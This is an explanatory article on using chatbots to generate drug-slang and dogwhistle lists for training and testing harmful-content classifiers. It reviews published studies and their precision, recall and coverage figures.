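# Using chatbots to generate slang lists for training and testing harmful-content classifiers

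## What are slang lists for, and why ask a chatbot for one?

A harmful-content classifier is a program that labels whether a piece of text belongs to some category of harmful content, such as drug sales or hate speech. Social media companies run classifiers on posts, and AI companies run them on what people type into chatbots and what the chatbots write back. Public-health researchers use similar tools to find posts about drug use. All of these tools have difficulty because people often don't call things by their formal names. One remedy is a slang list, or lexicon, which matches informal or coded words to the things they stand for. Police agencies, academics and volunteers have long compiled such lists by hand. In the early 2020s, some teams began instead to request them from a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Such a model is trained on an enormous amount of text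 to continue whatever text it receives.

Developers usually build a classifier by giving it examples. In the traditional method described in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), people collect thousands of pieces of text, label each one safe or unsafe under a written policy, and train the classifier on them. The classifier isn't given the policy itself, so it can learn only what distinguishes the unsafe examples from the safe ones. These examples are the training data. Developers hold back other labelled examples, called test data, to check the classifier afterwards. *Datasets*, a lesson in Google's machine-learning course, recommends keeping the two sets separate because success on new examples is stronger evidence that a classifier works than success on familiar ones.

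If every drug example in the training data says "marijuana", the program has little basis for connecting "pot" with drugs, and a plain search for "marijuana" will miss "pot" entirely. Coded hate speech causes the same problem. In *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) took hateful messages, replaced the ordinary name of the targeted group with a coded one, and ran both versions through Perspective API, a toxicity detector in commercial use. The coded versions scored as far less toxic, though the intended readers would have understood both versions the same way. According to Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation*, people trying to avoid moderation notice as soon as a platform bans a word, and they invent another.

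### Kinds of coded words

Slang is the broadest category. It covers informal vocabulary, including words that aren't secret, such as "ammo" for ammunition. *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (Wu and Sun, 2025) still describes slang in general as a "daunting challenge" for language software.

A misspelling such as "fentanil", for the opioid fentanyl, is usually an accident. But Sperduti and Moreo (2025) point out in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* that people also misspell on purpose, for emphasis, to signal membership of a group or to escape censorship. A spelling invented to get past a filter often replaces characters with similar-looking ones. They give the harmless example of "cl0sed" for "closed", which a person reads easily but an exact-match search misses. "Algospeak" is a common name for wording that people adopt to evade automated censorship.

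A euphemism is an innocent-looking word or phrase that people use in place of the name of something illicit. The standard example is "pot", which can mean marijuana or a container. A dogwhistle has an ordinary meaning for most people and a second, often hateful, meaning for an in-group. Mendelsohn and colleagues give the example of "cosmopolitan", which most listeners take to mean "worldly" and some antisemites use to mean "Jewish". If challenged, the speaker can always claim to have meant the ordinary sense.

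These categories overlap ("pot" is both slang and a euphemism). For anyone compiling a list, a word's category matters less than whether the word also has an innocent use. Adding "fentanil" to a ban list does almost no harm, but Zhu and colleagues consider it "hopeless" to add a common word like "pot".

### What a team does with a list

A slang list can be used to filter text by keyword, write training sentences, or create test items. The same mistake in the list causes different problems in each use.

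Filtering is the oldest use of slang lists. The overwhelming majority of social media posts have nothing to do with opioids, so a common strategy in opioid research is to keep only the posts that contain at least one listed term, as Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*. Platforms also filter. Snapchat shows no search results for terms on a regularly updated list of slang and drug terms, according to Snap's *Expanding our Work to Combat the Fentanyl Epidemic*. Snap's *Combating Illicit Drugs* adds that the company's automated detection of dealers draws on information about slang and emojis from law enforcement, including the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA).

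In a filter, a listed term that nobody uses does almost no harm, since it matches nothing. An ambiguous term can do a lot of harm, depending on what happens to the matches. If a person or a second program reviews them, the irrelevant ones are tolerable. In *Using GPT-3 to Build a Lexicon of Drugs of Abuse Synonyms*, Carpenter and Altman (2023) would rather flag irrelevant posts than miss relevant ones, because a reviewer can throw out bad matches but nobody can search a whole platform for the posts that never matched. If the filter acts alone, the bad matches harm its users. *Facebook Users Notice Drug-Related Terms Like ‘Acid’ Missing from Search Results*, from the news site Heavy, reported that Facebook searches for many drug-related terms came back empty, and that groups with a word like "acid" in their names had stopped showing up.

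To make training data, a team puts each listed term into sentences, or has a model write the sentences (synthetic data), and labels them harmful. An ordinary word listed by mistake is probably more troublesome here than in a filter, because the classifier can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of harm if the harmful examples share it. The team then has to notice the problem, find the sentences behind it and train again, whereas someone can delete a bad filter entry in a minute. The damage from a missing term is harder to predict, because the classifier may still catch a post from the words around the term.

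Errors in test items don't affect users directly, but they make the classifier's score less reliable. If the list lacks a term, the classifier isn't tested on it, and the score may be too high. The classifier also loses points for correctly ignoring any false term on the list. Zhu and colleagues had a similar problem when they tested a method for finding drug euphemisms in forum posts. They used a DEA list as the answer key, while acknowledging that no such list could be "comprehensive or error-free". Across their datasets, the method also found real euphemisms that were missing from the answer keys, and these were counted as mistakes.

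Using one list for both training and testing is probably the worst arrangement. The classifier learns the list's errors, and the test then scores those errors as correct. Splitting the sentences into separate training and test sets does not help, because the slang in both sets comes from the same list.

### Counting terms and counting posts

Precision is the share of the items a list or classifier picks out that are correct. Recall is the share of the correct items that it picks out. With TP for true positives (correct items picked out), FP for false positives (wrong items picked out) and FN for false negatives (correct items missed):

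- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays near the lower one when they are far apart. Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is a poor guide when harmful posts are rare. In an example from Google's course, only 1% of cases are positive, so a model that always answers "negative" is 99% accurate even though it is useless.

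All of these measures depend on whether one counts terms or posts. Coverage is recall counted in terms, or the share of the slang terms in use that a list contains. A list can have good coverage and still miss most of the posts it is meant to catch, or have poor coverage and catch most of them.

Suppose a community has ten slang terms for a drug, one of which is an everyday word. Two teams each list eight terms, six of them real and two that nobody uses. In a set of 1,000 posts that each mention the drug by one slang term, 600 use the everyday word, which also appears in 9,000 posts unrelated to drugs. The other nine terms appear in the remaining 400 posts and have no innocent meaning. List A includes the everyday word and five other terms that together appear in 300 posts. List B omits the everyday word, and its six real terms together appear in 320 posts.

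| What is counted | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms, either list | 6/8 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% (coverage) | 67% |
| Posts, list A | 900/9,900 = 9% | 900/1,000 = 90% | 17% |
| Posts, list B | 320/320 = 100% | 320/1,000 = 32% | 48% |

The two lists are equally good if judged by counting terms, but they have nearly opposite flaws as filters. List A finds most of the drug posts but returns far more irrelevant ones, while list B returns only drug posts but misses two thirds of them.

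The numbers are invented, but how often real terms appear varies at least this much. Carpenter and colleagues searched a 1% sample of one month's tweets for three ambiguous opioid terms. One appeared in 492 tweets and another in 57,052, yet each would count as one entry on a list.

What counts as a correct entry also matters. The people who checked terms for Carpenter and Altman accepted a term if they found at least one person online clearly using it for the drug, even if the word usually meant something else. That rule is sensible for a dictionary, but it doesn't show how many of the posts a term retrieves will be about the drug.

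Coverage is also hard to measure, since nobody has a complete list of the terms in use. Zhu and colleagues decided that they could not measure recall at all. Some terms in their reference lists never appeared in the posts they had collected, and others might have appeared only in their innocent sense.

### The lists that came before

Much of this work relies on reference lists from the DEA, the agency that enforces federal drug law in the United States. The DEA published *Drug Slang Code Words* in May 2017 and replaced it with *2018 Slang Terms and Code Words* (2018) in July 2018. The first ran to seven pages and the second to 125, with thousands of terms, according to Fox 11 Los Angeles' *From Abajo to Z-Bars* (2018). A reader can look up a drug to find its slang names or a slang name to find the drug. The 2018 edition also covers measurements, locations and weapons. Both lists are unclassified,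 though the agency wrote them for the police.

Each edition describes itself as a "ready reference for law enforcement personnel" and includes a warning that additions, deletions and corrections are "inevitable" because the drug scene keeps changing. The DEA likewise described the sheet of drug emojis it released in 2021 as "a representative sample", Marijuana Moment reported.

Some people online ridiculed the 2018 list for its odder marijuana entries. Wade Sparks, a DEA special agent and spokesman, defended them to the reporter Kat Tenbarge in *A DEA Agent Explains How the Agency Gets Its Absurd Weed Slang*. He said the terms came from regional offices, police, analysts, informants and other federal agencies, and that people somewhere in the country did use them. He recalled hearing a new heroin term from one agent in the morning and finding that another agent, in the same place on the same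 day, had no idea what it meant. The strange entries may well be genuine, but the alphabetical list mixes very local terms with ones the whole country knows.

Rare or ambiguous entries hardly matter to a police officer, who starts with a suspicious message, already knows the context, and looks up a word. A filter instead starts with the word and pulls in every post that contains it. Researchers have used the DEA list for filtering anyway, partly because they had nothing better. Zhu and colleagues called it the most reliable ground truth available to them, and Carpenter and colleagues included it among the six lexicons they compared with language models.

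For coded hate, Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of 340 dogwhistles, with over 1,000 variant forms, from academic work, press coverage, blogs and volunteer-run wikis. Each entry has an explanation with a linked source and at least one real example in context. Such careful work is slow, and they too expect the glossary to need constant additions.

### What a chatbot seems to offer

Chatbots are attractive because they are fast. A team can get a list in seconds and reuse the request for another drug by changing one word. Carpenter and Altman did this for 98 drugs and stressed how little effort it took compared with RedMed, an earlier drug lexicon whose makers had to train their own model on Reddit comments. The list is also easy to understand, since anyone can see which term caused a post to be flagged.

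Another reason to ask a chatbot is breadth, especially for language that its users try to hide. A researcher outside a hateful in-group may not know that a dogwhistle exists, and so cannot search for it. Mendelsohn and colleagues hoped that a model trained on large portions of the internet might produce terms that a manual search would miss.

Methods that search real posts also depend on getting access to them. Zhu and colleagues used about 1.27 million posts from 46 Reddit forums, several of which Reddit banned in 2018. Carpenter and colleagues used tweets from September 2022 because that was the last month available before major changes at Twitter. A team that asks a model for a list does not have to collect or store anyone's posts, so it avoids both the expense and the privacy questions.

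Carpenter and Altman, however, began every request with three known synonyms from RedMed, so their method still relied indirectly on Reddit users' posts. Their model, GPT-3, had finished training in late 2019 and contained nothing later, so a generated list can go out of date just as the DEA's does. A newer model has a later cutoff, and one that can search the web may partly avoid the problem. *Pharmacovigilance in the digital age*, a review of research that monitors drug use through social media, calls such lexicons "a valuable starting point" but finds that they typically cover few drugs and often lack thorough evaluation.

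A model can also supply a term with no record of who uses it or where. Carpenter and Altman thought the method was worthwhile, but warned that GPT-3 gave such plausible answers that it was very hard to tell the true ones from the invented ones.

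## How is a list generated, and how much of it is correct?

Carpenter and Altman still provide the fullest published account of getting a slang list out of a language model. They used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that is now several generations old, so their figures are a poor guide to what a current chatbot would do. Their account is still worth following closely because they describe every stage and had people check about 2,400 of the terms by hand.

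### Choosing the drugs and the seed terms

The researchers started from the 543 substances that the DEA controlled in July 2022. Of these, 131 also had entries in RedMed, an earlier lexicon drawn from Reddit comments. Each request to GPT-3 would include three known synonyms as seed terms, so they dropped the 33 drugs that had fewer than three usable ones, leaving 98. They classed 22 of the 98 as widely discussed because a Google search of Reddit for the drug's name returned roughly 10,000 pages or more.

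They chose the seeds carefully, using single-word brand names and other established names, close misspellings, and the markings stamped on pills. They left out RedMed terms based on a Google search or a slang dictionary, because more of those were wrong and GPT-3 tended to follow irrelevant examples with more irrelevant terms. They also left out phrases like "quit taking xanax" (Xanax is a brand name for the sedative alprazolam), which lead only to more phrases containing a word already on the list.

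This choice probably had the side effect of skewing the output away from street slang. GPT-3 continues whatever pattern it receives, and here the pattern was mostly brand names and misspellings.

For a drug with no RedMed entry, Carpenter and Altman suggest gathering a few synonyms by hand from slang dictionaries or social media. The alternative is to prompt the model without examples and check its answers manually.

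### A numbered list with a blank at the end

The prompt began with "ways to say" and the drug's name, followed by a numbered list of three randomly chosen seed terms and a "4." for the model to continue from. A program extracted the new terms from the list. This process ran 1,000 times for each drug, with the seed terms redrawn each time.

The researchers had tried other wordings on a small scale, including a request written in slang and an imaginary conversation between two drug users, but the replies varied too much for a program to extract terms from them in bulk. They used three seeds partly because GPT-3 tended to end its lists at three items or at ten, so a list that already had three often gained seven more. The average was only about four per query, with 1,000 queries yielding 3,880 terms per drug. Removing duplicates left 1,426.

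### Why a high temperature gave more terms

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software picks a token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature changes the probabilities. A token with probability p at temperature 1 has a probability proportional to p^(1/T) at temperature T.

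Suppose three continuations have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, these become about 99%, 1% and 0.01%. The rarest one would appear about once in 100 queries at temperature 1 and about once in 8,000 at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token, so nearly all the variety has to come from changing the seeds.

Carpenter and Altman tested four temperatures from 0 to 1 on alprazolam, along with three values each of two other settings and two versions of the prompt. For each of the 72 combinations, they ran 1,000 queries and counted the distinct terms that passed their filters and weren't already in RedMed. Higher temperatures clearly produced more of these terms. Smaller tests on heroin and on benzphetamine, a much less discussed drug, showed the same trend.

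The other two settings, the frequency penalty and the presence penalty, discourage the model from repeating itself. Raising them had little effect beyond a small drop in the number of new terms. This may be because misspellings of a drug's name share most of their letters, so a penalty on repeated fragments makes them less likely. The final run used a temperature of 1 and no penalties.

This test only counted the terms that passed an automatic filter, and hand-labelling later showed that the filter let through many wrong ones. Carpenter and Altman don't report precision at each temperature, so the extra terms may have been less accurate than those from a lower temperature.

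### Why counterexamples gave fewer

In early trials, GPT-3 often gave a different drug with the same medical use, such as another anti-anxiety medicine when asked for synonyms of alprazolam. To prevent this, Carpenter and Altman wrote a second prompt that listed four drugs that were not synonyms for alprazolam, then started a list of real synonyms with two seed terms and a blank third line.

This version produced so many fewer new terms that they didn't repeat the comparison on the other two drugs. They don't explain the difference, but the layout may be partly responsible. If GPT-3 tended to stop at three items or ten, a list that already had two could end after one new term, whereas the original prompt started at four, past the first stopping point. The new prompt also had one fewer seed, so it varied less from query to query.

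Neither explanation concerns whether counterexamples reduce errors. A prompt that yields a third as many terms might still be better if most of them are correct, but the experiment as reported doesn't show whether that is so.

### Two automatic filters

The drug-name filter deleted any term that was the generic name of a different drug in RedMed. It required few resources and targeted the same mistake as the counterexamples.

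The search filter was a program that searched Google for each generated term, first alone and then with "pill", "drug" and "slang" added, because many slang words have other meanings and a search for the term alone might return nothing about drugs. It kept the term if the drug's generic name appeared in the title or preview text of any of the first ten results. The cutoff of ten came from a trial on alprazolam that checked the first 30 results, in which the proportion of real terms fell sharply after about the tenth.

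A term that GPT-3 made up will usually fail the filter, because no page connects it with the drug. But the filter only checks that the term and the drug's name occur close together, not that they mean the same thing. It can also reject real slang, because a page that explains a street name for "Xanax" without mentioning "alprazolam" would not count.

### What the hand-labelling found

People with experience in drug-related data work then checked every term for two drugs, alprazolam and fentanyl. They searched the web and Reddit's drug forums and consulted existing slang lists.

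GPT-3 produced 1,019 different terms for alprazolam, of which 269 were real synonyms, a precision of 0.264. For fentanyl it produced 1,428, of which 314 were real, a precision of 0.220. So about three quarters of the raw output was wrong. RedMed lacked 221 of the 269 real terms for alprazolam and about 278 of the 314 for fentanyl.

The table gives the scores Carpenter and Altman report for each set of filters. The frequency filter drops any term that GPT-3 generated only once.

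| Drug | Filters | Precision | Recall | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alprazolam | None | 0.264 | 1.000 | 0.418 | 0.642 |
| Alprazolam | Drug name | 0.285 | 0.996 | 0.443 | 0.664 |
| Alprazolam | Drug name, frequency | 0.567 | 0.487 | 0.524 | 0.501 |
| Alprazolam | Drug name, search | 0.698 | 0.859 | 0.770 | 0.821 |
| Alprazolam | All three | 0.859 | 0.431 | 0.574 | 0.479 |
| Fentanyl | None | 0.220 | 1.000 | 0.361 | 0.585 |
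| Fentanyl | Drug name | 0.232 | 1.000 | 0.377 | 0.602 |
| Fentanyl | Drug name, frequency | 0.521 | 0.465 | 0.491 | 0.475 |
| Fentanyl | Drug name, search | 0.568 | 0.793 | 0.662 | 0.735 |
| Fentanyl | All three | 0.770 | 0.395 | 0.522 | 0.438 |

Recall here is the share of GPT-3's own real terms that survived the filtering, which is why the unfiltered lists score a perfect 1.000. It takes no account of real terms that GPT-3 never produced, so it isn't coverage. The F2 score is like F1 but gives more weight to recall: F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall). (The formula in the paper has a 2 where the 4 should be, but the scores in its table match the standard version.)

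The drug-name filter removed only about 80 terms from the alprazolam list and about 75 from the fentanyl list. The search filter removed many more. Together, the two filters reduced the number of wrong alprazolam terms from 750 to about 100, but also removed 38 real ones. For fentanyl, they reduced the number of wrong terms from 1,114 to about 190, but also removed 65 real ones.

Carpenter and Altman chose this pair of filters for the final lexicon because it had the best F1 and F2 scores for both drugs. They also write that it had the highest recall, but their table shows higher recall for the drug-name filter alone, which kept nearly every real term. Even after both filters, about 30% of the alprazolam list and 43% of the fentanyl list was wrong. Anyone who needs a cleaner list can add the frequency filter using data included in the published lexicon. This raises precision to 0.859 for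 alprazolam and 0.770 for fentanyl but removes more than half of the real terms.

### What repetition shows

According to the labels, how often GPT-3 produced a term is a partial guide to whether the term is real. Among terms that passed the drug-name filter, only 137 of the 708 alprazolam terms that it produced exactly once were real (19%). For fentanyl, 168 of the 1,075 terms produced once were real (16%). Most of the terms that it produced more than 15 times were real.

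But the most repeated terms included some obvious errors. Two of the five most common answers for alprazolam were Ativan and Zoloft, which are brand names of other drugs that also treat anxiety. This probably happens because these names often appear together in the internet text used to train the model, in lists of medicines and in conversations among patients. A numbered list that starts with Xanax looks a lot like a list of anti-anxiety drugs. Asking again repeats the error because it comes from a strong pattern in the training text.

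The drug-name filter missed both because it contained only generic names. RedMed also records brand names, and adding them to the filter would presumably have caught both. The search filter did catch them.

Rare answers were also more valuable than their poor precision suggests. Discarding answers that appeared only once in 1,000 queries would have removed slightly over half of the real terms for each drug. That so many real terms appeared only once also suggests that another thousand queries would have found more, along with many more wrong ones. After the search filter, 125 of the one-off fentanyl terms were real and 152 were wrong, a much better ratio than before. Carpenter and Altman therefore left out the frequency filter.

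### What counted as a synonym

All of these figures depend on a generous definition of a synonym. A term counted if one clear example of its use could be found online. Brand names from any country and names in other languages also counted.

The five most common answers for fentanyl were all correct under this definition, but all five were brand names or variant spellings, as were the three correct answers among alprazolam's top five. None of these is the kind of slang used in coded drug talk, and a pharmaceutical database would supply the brand names without a language model. Carpenter and Altman don't report how many of the 269 and 314 synonyms were street slang. Given how many brand names and misspellings GPT-3 produced, its precision at naming slang alone could be well below 0.264.

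The definition also favours the search filter. The labelling and the filter both relied on evidence from the web, so they were bound to agree to some extent. A term that people use only in private messages would fail both tests, and the filter's rejection of it would have counted as a success.

The same goes for any term too new to have left a trace. Carpenter and Altman acknowledge that the filter suppresses plausible new slang and that their evaluation would miss it too. They don't think this matters much, because a term nobody uses doesn't help track drug trends. That's a fair answer for invented terms, but it is less reassuring for real terms that are a few weeks old, which are the ones a moderation team most wants to find.

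### The reviewers' objections

The journal published the peer reviews by EL-Sappagh and Cruickshank in *Review Reports*. EL-Sappagh raised the basic problem when he asked, "who said that the result after the three filters is correct?" He asked what benchmark the results should be compared with, and whether frequent repetition was enough to establish that a term was a synonym. He also asked how the authors could be sure that their hand-picked settings were the best, and whether they had tried other prompt formats. He recommended acceptance in the second round.

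The published paper addresses correctness through hand-labelling, but only for two of the 98 drugs. Carpenter and Altman acknowledge that a few labels may be wrong, but think such errors are too rare to affect their conclusions. They report no test in which two people labelled the same terms independently, so readers have to take the error rate on trust. They also compare the output with RedMed, which contained only 18% of the real alprazolam terms that GPT-3 produced and 11% of the real fentanyl terms. This shows that GPT-3 found real terms that RedMed lacked, but not that it did better than another method given the same time and money.

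They concede that manual tuning of the settings may have missed the best combination, but think this unlikely because they had already chosen extreme values, the highest temperature and the lowest non-negative penalties. That reasoning holds for temperature, but the penalties could go down to −2 and the trend in their data favoured lower values, so zero was only the edge of the range they had tried. Cost was the main obstacle to a wider search, since both OpenAI and Google charged for every query.

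### The other 96 drugs

The final lexicon has an average of 141 terms per drug, 132 of which are not in RedMed. The 22 widely discussed drugs average 293 terms each. To estimate how many terms are real, Carpenter and Altman assume that the precision for fentanyl after filtering, 0.568, applies to every drug. On that assumption, about 80 terms are real for the average drug and 166 for a widely discussed one.

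The assumption is shaky, because alprazolam and fentanyl are both among the most widely discussed drugs. Drugs in that group had 1,259 different raw terms on average, of which 23% passed the filters. The published averages imply that the other 76 drugs had more raw terms, about 1,470 each, of which only about 7% passed. GPT-3 may have mostly made up terms when its training data contained little slang for a drug, or its terms may have been just as accurate but with fewer web pages to confirm them. No terms for the less discussed drugs were labeled by hand, so the precision of most of the lexicon is unknown.

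No one seems to have measured how well the GPT-3 lexicon finds posts. Carpenter and colleagues compared six lexicons with newer language models in 2026, but they didn't include this one.

### List generation since GPT-3

ChatGPT came out while Carpenter and Altman were preparing their paper, and they thought it might do better. *Impromptu Cybercrime Euphemism Detection* (2024) includes ChatGPT's lists of drug euphemisms in an appendix, with 20 entries for a typical drug. Some of the old mistakes are still there. One entry for alprazolam is a nickname for its whole class of sedatives, and one for amphetamine is the usual short name for methamphetamine, a different drug. The lists also include brand names, which are hardly euphemisms. These are isolated examples, so they don't show what share of the entries is correct.

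Carpenter, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reused the GPT-3 list in *Which social media platforms facilitate monitoring the opioid crisis?* to estimate how much people discuss opioids on 11 platforms. They took validated GPT-3 terms for five opioids, removed those with common non-drug meanings, and kept the 20 that GPT-3 had generated most often. Choosing terms by how often GPT-3 generated them makes more sense here than it did in 2023, because losing rare terms matters less in a list of 20.

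They also found no algospeak, such as spellings with a digit in place of a letter, among the GPT-3 terms, so they asked GPT-4 for a separate list of algospeak terms. The main article doesn't report how many of GPT-4's suggestions were real. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the best way to find new slang may be to look in the posts themselves rather than ask a model.

Newer models are still prompted with examples and their output filtered afterwards, though mostly for other purposes. *Phonemizing User-Generated Text* (2026), which converts informal online writing into pronunciations, gives GPT-5.4-mini real examples of informal spellings and asks for 100 to 200 more. It uses from a few dozen to over 200 examples, compared with the three given to GPT-3. In *Conceptizer* (2026), two models are told to be inclusive in proposing ordinary synonyms for a word in a sentence, and a third model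 judges the candidates. The third model does the filtering that Google search did in 2023. This is probably an improvement for common English words, but it could be worse for slang, since a judge without web access may never have seen the term either.

An invented term would be an error in a list for monitoring drug sales, but some researchers ask for invented terms. In one of their prompts, for example, Wu and Sun told the model to create words that don't exist in conventional English.

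No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the hand-labelled test with a current chatbot, with or without web search. Precision is probably higher now, because today's models are far more capable than text-davinci-002, and one that looks up each term before listing it is in effect applying the search filter. But like the filter, a lookup can't confirm terms that haven't reached the open web.

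A team that generates its own list can roughly estimate the list's precision in an afternoon by having two people each check the same random sample of 100 entries. The share they find correct will usually be within about ten percentage points of the precision of the whole list. It helps to count brand names, misspellings and street slang separately.

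## How many of a community's real terms does a model name?

Checking a sample of a list's entries gives a fair estimate of its precision but not of its coverage, because the sample can't include terms the list is missing. Measuring coverage requires a reference list of real terms. No complete one exists, so every published coverage figure depends on which one the researcher used.

The recall figures in the GPT-3 drug study don't measure how many of a community's terms the model names, because Carpenter and Altman used the model's own output as the reference list. The unfiltered list would have had perfect recall even if GPT-3 had found only three real synonyms for fentanyl instead of 314. Carpenter and Altman report how many of GPT-3's terms were in RedMed, but not how many of RedMed's terms GPT-3 missed.

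### The choice of reference list

A glossary compiled by hand is a better reference because the model had no part in making it. Mendelsohn and colleagues used their glossary of 340 dogwhistles as a stand-in for a complete list, which they knew they couldn't get.

But many of a glossary's terms may not appear on the platform a team wants to moderate. Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024), in *Making FETCH! Happen*, searched for the 340 dogwhistles in about 300,000 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right, and found only 77. They found 177 in a sample of seven million tweets, even though they had picked a million of those tweets for containing a glossary term. Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, found matches for 327 in Reddit comments and US Congressional records. All three searches matched words rather than meanings, so some matches were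 probably innocent uses.

Suppose a model names 60 of the 77 glossary terms found in the Gab posts, and no others. That is 18% of the whole glossary but 78% of the glossary terms that occur in the posts. A team moderating Gab would care more about the second figure, and Sasse and colleagues calculate recall that way. Neither figure includes terms that Gab's users use but the glossary lacks.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as one term. In *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025), sociologists who study online extremism checked 3,050 candidate words from each of two forums. They accepted 1,401 from a forum for incels (men who blame women for their lack of a partner) and 399 from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. Of the incel terms, 570 contain one of seven word parts that members keep combining into new words, so no list of them can ever be complete. Mendelsohn and colleagues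 avoid some of this trouble by grouping over 1,000 variant forms under their 340 entries.

### GPT-3 and the dogwhistle glossary

Mendelsohn and colleagues tested text-davinci-002, the same version of GPT-3 that Carpenter and Altman used. Each prompt gave one of five definitions of a dogwhistle and then asked for examples. They worded the request 51 ways: 17 asked for dogwhistles in general, 25 for ones aimed at a particular social group, and nine for ones that a particular in-group uses. They also spelled "dogwhistle" three ways and collected five answers to each prompt. If they tried every combination, GPT-3 wrote 3,825 lists. Unlike the prompts in the drug study, these included no seed terms.

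A glossary entry counted as named if it appeared in at least one list. GPT-3 named 153 of the 340 entries, or 45%, but the share differed greatly between the glossary's two registers, or styles of language. Formal dogwhistles began offline or are phrases that a mainstream politician might use, such as "family values". Informal ones began online and would be out of place in a political speech. The counts for each register below are calculated from the published percentages.

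| Register | In the glossary | Named by GPT-3 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, offline | 193 | 134 | 69.4% |
| Informal, online | 147 | 19 | 12.9% |
| Both | 340 | 153 | 45.0% |

GPT-3 can print emojis, but it named none of those in the glossary. The only symbol it named consists of ordinary punctuation marks.

Coverage also varied with the in-group. GPT-3 named all of the formal Islamophobic terms, 83.3% of the white supremacist ones, 80.3% of the racist ones, 71.7% of the antisemitic ones and 44.8% of the transphobic ones. The glossary has only 16 Islamophobic entries in total, so the perfect score is based on few terms. GPT-3 named under 20% of the informal terms for each of these groups.

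Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest several reasons for the poor result on transphobic terms. Many are recent, and many are emojis that people put in screen names and profiles, which may rarely appear in training data made up mainly of posts and articles. They also suspect that GPT-3 may have memorized articles that expose particular phrases as dogwhistles. That would help explain the gap between the registers, since journalists probably write more about politicians' phrases than about forum jokes.

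To measure precision, the researchers checked 154 candidate terms by hand. Precision averaged 66.8% across six types of prompt, ranging from 50% for requests about transphobic dogwhistles to 91.3% for general requests. Common mistakes were openly stated stereotypes or conspiracy theories, which aren't coded, and phrases that often accompany a dogwhistle. Some terms marked wrong may have been real dogwhistles missing from the glossary, so the true precision could be somewhat higher.

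GPT-3's 45% coverage and 67% precision were measured on different sets of terms. The coverage figure counts any real term that GPT-3 named even once in thousands of lists, whereas the precision figure is for the 154 candidates, which had each appeared in at least 4% of the answers. A list of everything GPT-3 named would also include its rare answers, and in the drug study, more than 80% of the answers that GPT-3 gave only once were wrong. A team that asked for dogwhistles only once would presumably get much less than 45% coverage.

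### If most of the terms are informal

The 45% figure is an average that depends on the glossary's mix of terms, 57% of which are formal. An online community's own vocabulary is likely to be much less formal. If GPT-3's rates for each register stay the same, then:

coverage = (informal share × 12.9%) + (formal share × 69.4%)

If a community used 200 terms, 180 informal and 20 formal, GPT-3 would name about 23 of the informal terms and 14 of the formal ones, or 37 in total (about 19%). If half the terms were informal and half formal, it would name about 41%.

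The real share may be even lower than 19%, because every term in the glossary came from a published source, and a model is less likely to know terms that no outsider has written about. But the 37 terms could be the community's most common ones, in which case a filter using them would catch well over 19% of the relevant posts. These rates are for political dogwhistles, and drug slang may be easier or harder for a model to name.

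### Explaining a term is easier than naming it

In another experiment, Mendelsohn and colleagues gave GPT-3 dogwhistles and asked for their hidden meanings. They tested 480 forms of the glossary terms with 12 prompts each, and one of the researchers read all 5,760 answers. GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning of 80.3% of the dogwhistles at least once, although it had named only 45% of them.

The wording of the prompt strongly affected the results. Some prompts defined "dogwhistle" first, and some asked what a term "secretly" means. The table gives the share of answers that contained the hidden meaning.

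| Prompt | Without "secretly" | With "secretly" |
|---|---|---|
| No definition | 8.5% | 29.6% |
| Definition included | 43.7% | 54.3% |

Informal terms were harder here as well: 29.4% of the answers about them were correct, compared with 56.0% for formal terms.

Similarly, most people understand many more words than they could list on request. When a prompt includes a term, a language model is more likely to produce the text that usually surrounds it. A request for examples contains no such clue, so the model is more likely to produce better-known terms than rare ones. The 80.3% is therefore a poor guide to what a generated list will contain. Someone who gets good explanations of a few slang words from a chatbot has learned very little about how many it would have listed.

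The figure also overstates how well GPT-3 understands the terms. The best prompts stated that the term had a hidden meaning, which a moderator reading an ordinary-looking post may not suspect. And because every term in the experiment was a dogwhistle, the experiment could not measure how often GPT-3 would find a hidden meaning in an innocent word.

De Kock and colleagues included ordinary words when they asked models to pick out in-group language. The best model, Llama 3.3, had an F1 score of 80.0% for the incel forum and 64.4% for Stormfront. In a separate test on confirmed incel terms, experts judged 44.7% of its definitions correct when the prompt contained no posts from the forum, and 90.3% when it contained ten. The model also refused a few requests because the term was hateful.

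*Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language* (Mehta and Giunchiglia, 2025) covers milder vocabulary, the slang of children born since 2010. Mehta and Giunchiglia collected 100 expressions by watching gaming, social media and video platforms and by talking with 24 children aged 11 to 14. A typical expression, "let him cook", can be sincere encouragement or mockery.

The researchers asked GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3 to explain each expression, describe how its meaning varied between platforms, and identify ways it could be harmful. The paper doesn't give the exact model versions. A group of 24 children, 18 parents and 12 professional moderators did comparable tasks.

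| Task | Children | Parents | Moderators | GPT-4 | Claude | Gemini | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic meaning | 98% | 68% | 72% | 64.2% | 68.1% | 62.4% | 58.3% |
| Context | 96% | 42% | 45% | 52.3% | 56.2% | 48.7% | 42.1% |
| Safety | 92% | 35% | 38% | 38.4% | 42.3% | 36.2% | 32.5% |

The models did about as well as the adults. The models' low safety scores are surprising because the prompt explicitly asked for "potential safety concerns or harmful interpretations". The children's near-perfect scores are less surprising because Mehta and Giunchiglia graded answers against interpretations that children had approved.

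The study doesn't measure coverage because the models weren't asked to list the expressions. But a model that can't explain an expression shown to it is unlikely to produce it unprompted with the right meaning. The scores for basic meaning are therefore probably a rough upper limit on how many of the 100 expressions the models could have named.

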